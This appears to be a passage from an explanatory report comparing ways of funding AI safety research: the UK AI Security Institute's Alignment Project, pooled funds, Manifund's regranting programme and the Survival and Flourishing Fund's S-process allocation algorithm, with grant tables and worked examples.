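The Alignment Project is much larger and more formal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened it in July 2025 with £15 million from its first partners. Others, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined later and brought the total to £27 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, another pooled fund, is also a partner.

Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute began with a short form, including up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. The institute assessed whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something useful, and whether the team could carry it out. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those projects shared the whole £27 million,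 they received £450,000 each on average, more than ten times the usual grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Each team shortlisted for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project was due to spend four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a panel independent of the assigned sponsors makes the final assessment. In practice, expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals.

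A separate group of advisers guides the project's research focus. It includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. The institute does not list scoring applications as one of the advisers' tasks, but an adviser can help an applicant by influencing which research the fund favours.

The partners do not have to follow the panel. The guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* warns that other funders may set their own grant terms. Some projects also have a particular funder. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The Alignment Project is therefore closer to a shared application process than to a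 single fund, although partners can leave the choice to the panel.

OpenAI appears to have contributed to a pooled fund without choosing the projects. It gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the money that arrived after the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of approved projects that the round can fund. This gives OpenAI less control over research that may criticise its products than it would have if it picked the projects itself.

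The process suits universities better than people working alone. Applicants need the backing of an eligible organisation, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after progress reports. A researcher with no employer would have to find a host organisation and another way to cover the first month's living costs.

The UK AI Security Institute's planned timetable allowed up to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision, which is quick for a competition of this size. When the institute announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to take new applications that summer. *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

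### Large donors behind the small ones

A pooled fund can have many donors and still depend heavily on a few of them. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, historically provided about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Bergal predicted in the report on the 2021 grants that small donors would not give enough and that the fund would rely mainly on larger ones.

In 2023 the fund tried to become more independent. Open Philanthropy stopped giving to it directly and instead added $2 for every $1 that other people gave. Two-thirds of the matched money still came from Open Philanthropy. The match let other donors decide how much the fund received, but it also made a poor year worse, because the fund lost $3 for every $1 those donors held back.

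The managers thought the fund was worth keeping even on a small budget. *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024) argues that the field needs funders who support researchers outside the large AI companies and counterbalance those companies' influence. It puts the minimum useful budget at well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. The fund's $1.2 million in 2025 barely reached that level.

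Pooled funds can also depend on their administrators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, ran it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was shutting down. The Forum, an industry association whose founding members are those four companies, has managed the fund itself since then.

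### Who answers for a bad grant

When a fund averages several people's scores, each of them can blame the others for a grant that fails. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers acknowledged in 2023 that their combined ranking probably did not match any one manager's views. But averaging lets colleagues stop a grant that only its investigator likes.

Naming the investigator beside each published grant addressed this problem well while the fund kept doing it. A donor could see that Bergal had approved the biology degree, read the doubts about it and decide whether to trust the next choice. But Bergal expected future reports to give most grants a single sentence, because the number of grants had grown and the managers were busy. The Transformative AI Fund promises quarterly reports with statistics on all its grants and full explanations for a selection, and asks donors to judge it by those reports.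 Donors can learn less about mistakes from a selection, particularly if the managers choose which grants to explain.

Donors have even less say over who will spend their money if the managers leave. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers left, part of its remaining money went to a team that donors had not chosen. The outgoing managers defended the transfer by saying that they owed donors the best use of the money within the fund's purpose, and that a new fund with no money could not have started making grants. They kept control of the rest because donors had trusted their judgement when giving it.

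## Regranting: giving individuals their own budgets

Regrantors each decide alone how to spend a budget of other people's money, and they usually have full-time jobs elsewhere. Manifund took the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund, which set aside more than $100 million for regrantors in 2022, a few months before it collapsed.

### How a Manifund regrant works

Regranting begins with a donation. The retired executive from the earlier example could give to the whole programme, add to the budget of a regrantor he trusts, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund asks large donors for a further 5 per cent towards its own costs. It had hoped donors would reward good regrantors by adding to their budgets, but it reported in its review of 2023 that individual donors gave mostly to specific projects.

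Manifund's most important decision is who gets a budget. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early, can spare at least five hours a month, and find leads through their ordinary work. It tries to choose people from different cities, research topics and employers. It mostly avoids people who can already direct money from other sources, because their favourite projects would probably get funded anyway. It made an exception in 2025 for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview, who could use a Manifund budget for small grants and for grants that Longview might not want to endorse in public. Anyone can apply to be a regrantor. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)*, fifteen people applied in the first week of the 2023 programme, and two of them had budgets by the end of that week.

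Regrantors' budgets have varied widely. In 2023 an anonymous donor picked five well-known people, who could spend up to about $400,000 each. Manifund added 11 less prominent regrantors with about $50,000 each, funded mainly by a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 each regrantor started with at least $100,000. For 2026, Manifund described two possible programmes. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

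Regrantors who do well can get larger budgets. A few weeks into the 2023 programme, Manifund added $50,000 each to the budgets of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* explains that they got the increases because both had been approaching promising people as well as reading applications.

The researcher who wants $50,000 for eight months could post a proposal on Manifund's site, where regrantors and the public can read it. Or a regrantor who once supervised her could offer the money before she thinks of asking. Manifund prefers grants where the regrantor knows the recipient personally, the recipient has raised less than about $1 million, and the money is needed soon. For example, it would rather Hubinger fund researchers he has mentored at MATS, a training programme, than MATS itself, which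 larger funders already know.

Once the regrantor has decided, Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount, a description of the project and the regrantor's reasons, which can include doubts. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, supported Timaeus but warned readers against deferring to him on its research. He had not had time to evaluate it in depth and was sceptical of the general approach. Manifund sends projects that need confidentiality to other funders.

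Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's purpose. Charities and individuals qualify, companies may qualify after further checks, and political campaigns never do. Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors can fund their own projects, though Manifund scrutinises these grants more closely. Dan Hendrycks used $250,000 of his budget for an online magazine published by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson wrote in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who admired the centre could have given to it directly.

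For urgent projects, the money can reach the recipient less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant, long before Coefficient Giving would usually finish investigating.

### Where the money went

By the middle of 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*. The 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million of the total. The table adds up the dashboard's rounded amounts for everyone who gave more than $100 in that programme.

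| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Largest single grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | $200,000 to Forethought, for research on AI strategy |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $100,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | $20,000 to each of two projects |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $85,000 for a feature film about people losing control to AI |
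| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new researchers |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $100,000 to Forethought |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $40,000 for theoretical alignment research |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 to Lightcone |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 each to Forethought and Lightcone |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $24,000 for research on isolating dangerous knowledge in AI models |
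| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $10,000 to each of three projects |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $25,000 to Lightcone |

Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Becker, who worked at the AI testing organisation METR, together gave 40 per cent of the money. Kidd, who runs MATS, and Chen, who helps run Manifund, made almost half of the grants but gave only 15 per cent of the money. Half of the grants were for about $6,000 or less and paid for things like a conference trip or a few weeks of someone's time, which few other funders would consider worth the paperwork. Four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money.

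Some of the larger grants do not follow Manifund's advice to stay small and local. Four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and is known to most people in the field. Mangla and Larsen defended their grants by saying that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders. That is a good reason to support it, but it has little to do with private knowledge.

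Until the last two weeks of 2023, Manifund expected the five large regrantors to leave much of their budgets unspent. Then three of them recommended so many grants that the money ran out, and Manifund refused two that it would have approved at another time. It concluded that the deadline had encouraged people to wait, and that some of the late grants could have gone to better projects, or to the same projects sooner.

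The 2025 programme spread its money more evenly over time, with no rush in the final quarter. Regrantors gave $480,000 in the first quarter, then $260,000, $400,000, $582,000 and $261,000 in the next four. The peak in early 2026 was mostly due to grants to Forethought, which received $365,000 from five regrantors in a single month.

### The FTX Future Fund's hundred regrantors

Nobody in the field has since matched the scale of the Future Fund's regranting programme. The fund invited 21 people to test it in February 2022 and had more than 100 regrantors by April. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) report in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most towards the lower end.

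FTX Future Fund set out the rules and pay for its regrantors in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. Regrantors had to find their own projects, handle all communication with the recipients and send a recommendation to the fund. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, and usually answered within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that similar donors already supported, because they wanted new projects. Any budget left after six months expired. Regrantors were paid based on the quality and volume of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund's staff later chose to support the same projects.

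Manifund changed two of these rules. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private, whereas Manifund publishes them with every grant. Secrecy protects regrantors from people who would befriend them to get money, but it also prevents applicants without connections from knowing whom to ask. Manifund's regrantors also started as unpaid volunteers. When asked about this at the launch, Manifund said that a fair pay scheme was hard to design and that the Future Fund's might have created bad incentives. Manifund had some reason to worry, since paying regrantors by volume encourages them to rush, and paying them for projects that staff later support encourages them to guess what the staff already like.

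By mid-June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of them, worth $11 million, were for AI. Eleven awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, while 110 awards below $50,000 totalled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund had set aside roughly $100 million for the programme, and Manifund later gave about that figure as the amount distributed, though the fund's June count was less than a third of it.

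Beckstead and colleagues preferred regranting to the public call for applications the fund ran in the same months. The call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 69 of them. It took more than twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting. Most regrants went to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm that had offered him a job.

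Staff estimated that about 80 per cent of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. The regrantors therefore contributed mainly by finding projects, and they seldom disagreed with staff about which ones were good. The fund was assessing its own programme after a few months, when hardly any of the projects could have produced results.

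The team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Knowing several regrantors did not protect recipients, because all the regrantors' budgets depended on the same fortune.

The damage also slowed other funders. Manifund says waits for grants became especially long afterwards, and gives this as one reason for starting its own programme. The programme's anonymous first donor had liked the Future Fund's arrangement and wanted something similar. Because Manifund's donors pay before regrantors spend, a donor's bankruptcy is less likely to leave an approved grant unpaid. The programme still depended on that one donor for $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million it had in 2023.

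### Whether a beginner's first $100,000 beats a professional's last

Manifund's case for regranting begins with speed and local knowledge. A regrantor in Sydney or at an AI company meets people whom a foundation's staff in San Francisco never will. A regrantor also has fewer grants to look after, and so has time to give feedback, introduce a new researcher to others and help raise more money. Manifund compares this to the help that startup founders get from early investors. And because one person decides, a strange but promising idea does not have to win over a committee. (A harmful one doesn't either.)

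In its appeal for 2026, Manifund also makes the bolder claim that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Suppose, for example, that a professional with $30 million funds the best projects first, and that the last $100,000 does 3 units of good per dollar. A robotics researcher knows two former students the professional has never met, whose projects would do 8 and 5 units per dollar. If each project needs $50,000, the researcher's first $100,000 does more good than the professional's last, even though the professional is much better at judging grants. The researcher's next $100,000 may do less, because there are no more students to fund.

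The comparison is fair to a donor deciding where to send an extra $100,000, since the professional has already made the best grants on the list. But it assumes a good deal:

- The regrantor knows of projects that are worth funding and that nobody else would fund.
- The regrantor will put in the hours to check them, despite having another job.
- The professional has already reached much weaker projects.
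- Manifund can tell beforehand which people have good grants to make.

The assumption about professionals is doubtful for Coefficient Giving. Its staff complain that they lack time to investigate good projects, so its last $100,000 may still go to something excellent. That does not defeat Manifund's argument, because a new regrantor adds time for investigating projects, which extra money for Coefficient Giving would not.

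Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* offers only limited support for the idea that regrantors benefit from local knowledge. Becker began in 2023 with a $50,000 budget and expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. Only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that he had met too few people in person that year, and that $50,000 was too little for the ideas his contacts might have suggested, such as a talented person starting a new organisation.

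Becker's grants may still have made a difference. Three of his recipients asked for funding only because of him, and others were hard for ordinary charities to support. He passed over some projects he liked because he thought better-informed funders would pay for them, and they did. He also worried about larger budgets, because he expected the value of one regrantor's grants to fall faster than a central organisation's. A single person sees fewer opportunities, and the early ones make that person look unusually good.

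If he is right, Manifund should be careful with its top-ups. The argument about the first $100,000 favours many small budgets, and someone who has just made three excellent grants may have run out of excellent ideas. But good early grants are some of the little evidence Manifund has about anyone's judgement, and regrantors who are known to have money may attract better proposals. Manifund points to its successes, above all an early grant to Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution, but these don't show how the effect of a regrantor's later grants compares with that of the first ones.

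Regranting is also easier to expand than a foundation. Manifund argues that hiring, training and managing full-time grantmakers is slow, whereas it can give someone a small budget and increase it if the grants look good. Managing a budget may also train people. Becker used his 2023 budget before he joined METR, and he has since moved to Anthropic.

### Regrantors who spend their own money

Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They had good judgement, but until recently they had no large sums to give because their wealth was in shares they could not sell. In 2026 Manifund planned to ask such people to fund part of their own budgets. It had already tried the idea with Leo Gao's programme of very small grants.

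People with at least $50,000 to give can also join as fully self-funded regrantors. They are really donors who use Manifund's services, since nobody has delegated money to them. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor for the recipients, gets the agreements signed and sends the payments. These services matter most to people with money in donor-advised funds, who could not otherwise easily cover a researcher's rent or a flight to a conference. Self-funded regrantors also see the proposals on the site and can discuss them with other regrantors, online or at dinners.

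The variant could bring in much more money than donors have given to the ordinary programme. But it weakens the selection of regrantors, because Manifund chooses the others for their judgement, while a self-funded regrantor mainly needs $50,000. However, self-funded regrantors lose their own money if a grant goes wrong.

Risking their own money may do less to make regrantors careful than one would expect. Becker found that he thought harder about Manifund's money than about his own donations. He attributed this partly to the stakes, but more to feeling responsible for whether a project happened and not wanting to look foolish in front of his peers. If others react the same way, self-funded regrantors will choose more carefully when they publish their reasons.

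Manifund also encourages regrantors to lend to companies or invest in them, especially when the amount is six figures. Any repayment or profit normally goes back into the regrantor's Manifund account, where it can fund another project. JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has arranged a $400,000 investment in Equistamp, a $350,000 investment in Seldon and a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch. Manifund argues that investments and loans make companies more disciplined with money than gifts do. They suit companies that expect to earn money, but a loan would leave a researcher who has no product in debt.

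A funder can also promise to buy finished work. Under one such agreement, a magazine called *The New Critic* received $10,000 for three long essays. The buyer knows what the money will produce, but this works only when someone can describe the result in advance, which is rarely possible in exploratory research.

### Criticisms and Manifund's answers

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises Manifund's team and website but says that many of its best regrantors seem inactive. In the discussion below the review, Manifund agreed that they were less active than it would like. The 2025 figures show the same problem, since three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced (O'Gara, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu) do not appear in the list of grants.

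When a regrantor is inactive, the programme loses the coverage that Manifund chose that person to provide. If a regrantor who understands AI hardware security makes no grants, someone else will spend the money, probably in another area. The money need not go to waste. Manifund expected some of its small regrantors to drop out in 2023 and planned their budgets accordingly, and the 2025 programme spent $2.0 million of its $2.1 million.

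The reviewer also thinks Manifund picks regrantors for their fame and pays too little attention to whether they understand what could make AI catastrophic. The reviewer objects to Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to start a company that aims to automate the economy, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose writing the reviewer blames for encouraging a race to build powerful AI. Manifund answered that it is less pessimistic about AI than the reviewer, that it wants a range of views, and that critics should judge regrantors by their grants. It thought a large grant by Aschenbrenner was good and noted that Besiroglu had made none. The reviewer was unimpressed by Aschenbrenner's grants and not reassured by Besiroglu's inactivity.

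It makes sense to judge regrantors by their grants once they have made some, but Manifund has to choose them before then. Its experience in 2023 supports part of the criticism. Manifund compared its five well-known regrantors with the 11 less prominent ones and scored the less prominent group's programme slightly higher, at 8 out of 10 against 7. The well-known group started five grants and contributed to 15, while the others started 11 and contributed to 41 with less than a third of the money. Manifund explained that famous people are busy and that $400,000 was too little to get them to spend much time on grants. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants.

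There are still reasons to keep some busy regrantors. They may come across good projects in their ordinary work. According to an editorial comment in Richardson's article, famous regrantors also make it easier for Manifund to raise money and make the programme look more legitimate. This helps Manifund, and perhaps every applicant, but it gives Manifund a motive to choose regrantors for their fame rather than for the quality of their grants.

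Manifund's wish list of regrantors for 2026 has 34 names, not all of whom had agreed to take part. If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to give each of them $50,000. Fifteen had been Manifund regrantors before and four more had received its grants, so over half already had ties to it. The category for people with unusual networks had one name, a student on leave from college, and Manifund acknowledged that it needed more people like that. A programme that relies on local knowledge should reach further beyond the people it already knows. Bringing back regrantors who chose well last time is safer for donors, but they have already used much of what they know.

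For applicants, the most important complaint is that regrantors may never read their proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund assigns each proposal to someone, whereas Manifund displays proposals on its site, where regrantors may not notice them. The reviewer looked through the open proposals and estimated that about two-thirds had no funding and around half of the rest were only partly funded. When Becker was a regrantor, he guessed that regrantors first heard about most funded projects outside the site. If that still holds, someone who posts a proposal without knowing a regrantor has much worse odds than the list of funded projects suggests.

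Manifund replied that its standard for a sizeable grant is probably similar to other funders', and that it looks harsher because other funders hide the applications they reject. That is a fair point about the odds, but applicants still don't learn whether anyone has considered their proposals. The reviewer suggested two easy improvements: publishing the share of projects that get funded, and emailing each regrantor a short list of proposals matching their interests. Manifund's staff cover part of the gap themselves. Chen spent half of his 2023 budget on projects that had applied through the site, and the public can fund proposals too. That year, 150 projects applied and forty individual donors gave $95,000.

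Manifund has since proposed searching for candidates more actively, for example by paying more attention to referrals, or by building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to identify people who should apply. This could find researchers who don't know any regrantors and wouldn't otherwise apply. It would also produce more proposals, and a regrantor would still need an hour to read each one.

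## The S-process: combining recommenders' judgements by algorithm

Regrantors are quick because they decide alone, but a regrantor who misjudges a project may have nobody to point out the mistake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its recommenders similar freedom but has them argue with one another before they decide. Each recommender then directs a share of the money, and a computer program calculates the grants from the numbers they submit, without the recommenders ever voting on whether to fund a project.

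The program and the meetings around it make up the S-process. The S stands for "simulation", because recommenders and funders can see what grants their current numbers would produce, then change a number and see the new result. Tallinn and Habryka developed it with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The first round, at the end of 2019, gave away about $2 million.

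### From the invitations to the final numbers

The fund's staff and the funders draw up a list of possible recommenders, and the staff invite people from it. In 2021 Tallinn chose the final group partly at random, after looking for a range of outlooks and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

Since 2024 the main round has had twelve recommenders, up from six, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six sit on the Main Track. Three sit on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI concentrating authority in a few hands, and three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Applicants can flag their project for either specialised track, but all twelve recommenders can fund any eligible application. An application normally becomes eligible when someone the fund trusts gives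 it a speculation grant, a small early payment. Recommenders can also add applications without one, but rarely do.

Recommenders first declare their ties to applicants, and the group votes on which ties are serious conflicts. A recommender with a serious conflict can answer questions about the project but stays out of the discussion and cannot give it money. The project still has a good chance of funding because the other recommenders can give it money.

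Each recommender then draws a marginal value function for every project they take seriously. This curve, f(x), shows how much good the next dollar would do if the project already had x dollars. The area under the curve up to a given amount is the total value of a grant of that size.

In 2021 recommenders used the software to adjust three settings for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which extra money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar at 10, thinks the project could use $100,000, and draws the curve as a straight line. The dollar after the first $50,000 is then worth 5. If the recommender thinks the project could use $400,000, that same dollar is worth 8.75. A project with bigger plans can therefore do better even if its grant is modest.

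The software does not let a curve rise. This matters because the software considers only $1,000 at a time. If every curve is flat or falling, a recommender who always takes the best available $1,000 also ends up with the best total. If curves could rise, the software might leave an excellent project unfunded because its first $1,000 would achieve nothing.

Some projects have a minimum useful amount. The researcher who wants $50,000 for eight months' work may be unable to leave her job for $10,000. A recommender can handle this by drawing a flat line up to $50,000, which overstates the value of a small grant. The researcher could still receive only $20,000 if the recommender's money runs out before her grant reaches $50,000.

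The recommenders meet several times to discuss their first set of curves. The software shows where they disagree most. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), they choose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they think is worth the time. They concentrate on disagreements that could change a grant, and can keep revising their curves until the end of the last meeting.

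Meanwhile the funder draws curves for the recommenders. Suppose Tallinn has $3 million to divide between recommenders A and B. He values the first dollar given to A at 10 and the first dollar given to B at 8, and each value falls by 2 for every million dollars that recommender receives to direct. The program gives A $2 million and B $1 million, because the next dollar to either would then be worth 6. In the second round of 2021, the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

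The funder can still change the result. Tallinn made some final adjustments to the amounts in 2025, and funders can also make grants that the process did not support. Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the second round of 2023 had finished. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the S-process itself resulted in $223,000 for the group.

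### How the program divides the money

Once the curves and shares are fixed, the calculation is short:

```
for each recommender r:
    left[r] = r's share of the budget
for each project p:
    given[p] = 0

repeat until every recommender has stopped:
    for each recommender r who has not stopped:
        p = the project where r's curve is highest at given[p]
        if left[r] is under $1,000,
           or r would rather keep the money than fund p:
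            r stops
        else:
            given[p] = given[p] + $1,000
            left[r]  = left[r]  - $1,000
```

The amount in `given[p]` includes money from every recommender, so if B has already paid for most of what a project needs, A's curve for it will be low and A's next $1,000 will probably go elsewhere. In 2021, recommenders showed that they wanted to keep money by drawing a curve for an imaginary project called "hold".

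For example, suppose A and B share a $200,000 budget equally. Three projects, P, Q and R, can each use $100,000, and every dollar up to that limit is equally valuable.

| Project | A's value per dollar | B's value per dollar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 5 |

On the first turn, A gives $1,000 to P and B gives $1,000 to R. They repeat this until P and R each have $100,000 and the money is gone, so Q gets nothing. If the program averaged the values instead, it would give Q its full $100,000 first and leave the other $100,000 for P and R, which tie.

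Taking turns favours P and R because each tops one recommender's list, while Q is second on both. Q would not benefit even if both recommenders raised its value to 9.9. The fund intends this result. It says alongside its results that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion.

One reason to prefer taking turns is that recommenders may use different scales. If A multiplies every value by ten, A's order of preference stays the same, so taking turns produces the same grants. Simple averaging would now give 50 for P, 33 for Q and 5 for R, and A would control where the first $100,000 went. Averaging also hurts projects that only one recommender understands. B may have given P a zero because B could not follow its mathematics.

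But in this example both recommenders would prefer the result of averaging. A's total, the sum of each project's dollars multiplied by A's value for it, is 1 million when the recommenders take turns. Under averaging, with the last $100,000 split between P and R, it is 1.1 million (600,000 from Q and 500,000 from P). B's totals are the same as A's. Neither recommender wants to fund Q alone, because each has a better use for the money, but both gain if they share the cost. This objection to taking turns does not depend on a common scale, because it compares each recommender's total under one method only with the same recommender's total under the other.

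To address this, the fund adds a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant with a share of the money and curves that average everyone else's. The fund weights the averages to give each real recommender equal influence, so no one can gain control by writing bigger numbers. In the example, if the simulated recommender had a third of the money, each of the three projects would get about $66,700. A and B would each value that result at about 1.07 million, which is more than they would get by taking turns without the simulated recommender but less than 1.1 million.

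The choice of method matters less when money is plentiful. With $300,000, all three projects would get everything they could use under either method. In the second round of 2021, no recommender would have spent the whole budget alone, so a project needed only one person who thought it was better than keeping the money. By 2026 this had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy to direct vastly more money than the round had. When good projects compete for limited money, a project loses much more by being everyone's second choice.

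The size of the numbers a recommender enters can also affect how widely they spread money. Suppose A believes P's first dollar is worth 100 times as much as Q's. If A enters 100 and 1, P's curve must fall by 99 per cent before A gives Q anything. If A enters 10 and 6 to look more moderate, the curve must fall by only 40 per cent. In 2021 nobody entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, although serious estimates of impact often do, so the recommenders probably funded more of their lower choices than their beliefs justified.

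### What happened in 2025

Recommendations in the 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, above the advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The amounts below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The last column divides each track's total by its number of recommenders.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Average per person |
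|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic mean recommender | simulated | none given | $3.58M | not applicable |

The three Freedom recommenders directed almost as much money as the six on the Main Track, and nearly eight times as much as the three on the Fairness Track. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom recommenders' judgement more, or the Fairness recommenders may have found fewer projects they wanted to fund.

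The track names are a poor guide to what the money paid for. Applications that flagged freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money must have gone to other applications. Applications that flagged only fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness recommenders gave to all applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that recommenders had crossed track boundaries substantially, so who the recommenders were mattered more to applicants than which track they flagged.

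Biosecurity was the largest cause after AI, at about $2.5 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The table shows four of the AI grants, which went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk; PIBBSS, which trains researchers from other fields; FAR.AI; and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
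|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI resembles project P in the example, as 97 per cent of its total came from the Freedom Track. FAR.AI resembles Q. All three tracks gave it a little, and the synthetic mean recommender supplied 74 per cent of its total. Without the synthetic recommender, FAR.AI might have received far less, though some real recommenders would then have had more money and might have reached it on their lists.

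The comparison is imperfect. The figure for the Freedom Track combines three people, so the support for MIRI may have come from one of them or from all three. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI, and the conflict rules would normally have stopped them from funding it, leaving at most four people who could have contributed to its $46,000. The synthetic mean recommender may have given MIRI nothing because the average value of the next dollar to MIRI was low once the Freedom recommenders had put in more than $1.5 million, so the zero does not prove that the group thought poorly of it.

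Both organisations also agreed to take part of the money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. These made up $1.392 million of MIRI's total and $719,000 of FAR.AI's. The program rated applicants higher if they accepted such terms, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise. Some of the support for MIRI and FAR.AI therefore came from the pledge rules rather than the recommenders' enthusiasm, and the published totals do not show how much.

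A recommender who thinks a project is harmful has little power over the calculation. In the worked example, P gets its $100,000 whether B considers it useless or dangerous, because the program never spends B's money on it. B can try to persuade A, or ask the fund to publish that a recommender disowns the grant. In 2025 two or more recommenders disowned a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received a recommendation for $667,000. The synthetic mean recommender supplied $108,000 of that, so averaging did not prevent the recommendation. A few very high values can keep an average up even when other recommenders strongly object.

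### The much larger round of 2026

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main round totalling $14 million to $28 million across three tracks. It also planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. These rounds would have their own recommenders, with results due by the end of November.

The main round's $63.13 million was almost twice the 2025 total. Much of the increase came from Moskovitz's share, but the remaining $34.1 million was still above the top of the planned range.

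Earlier rounds also exceeded their estimates. The figures up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The totals are not perfectly comparable, because some include early grants that turned out larger than the final recommendation.

| Round | Estimate beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $8M | $10M |
| 2023, first half | $10M | $21M |
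| 2023, second half | $9M–$21M | $21.3M, including $9.6M from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 main round | $5M–$15M | $19.9M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.3M |
| 2026 main round | $14M–$28M | $63.1M |

Funders can exceed the estimates. A funder who uses the S-process can see which projects just miss out and how those projects would use another million dollars, and can then decide to fund them. Tallinn can raise the budget when the applications are good, whereas when money ran short, a pooled fund like the Long-Term Future Fund could only raise its threshold.

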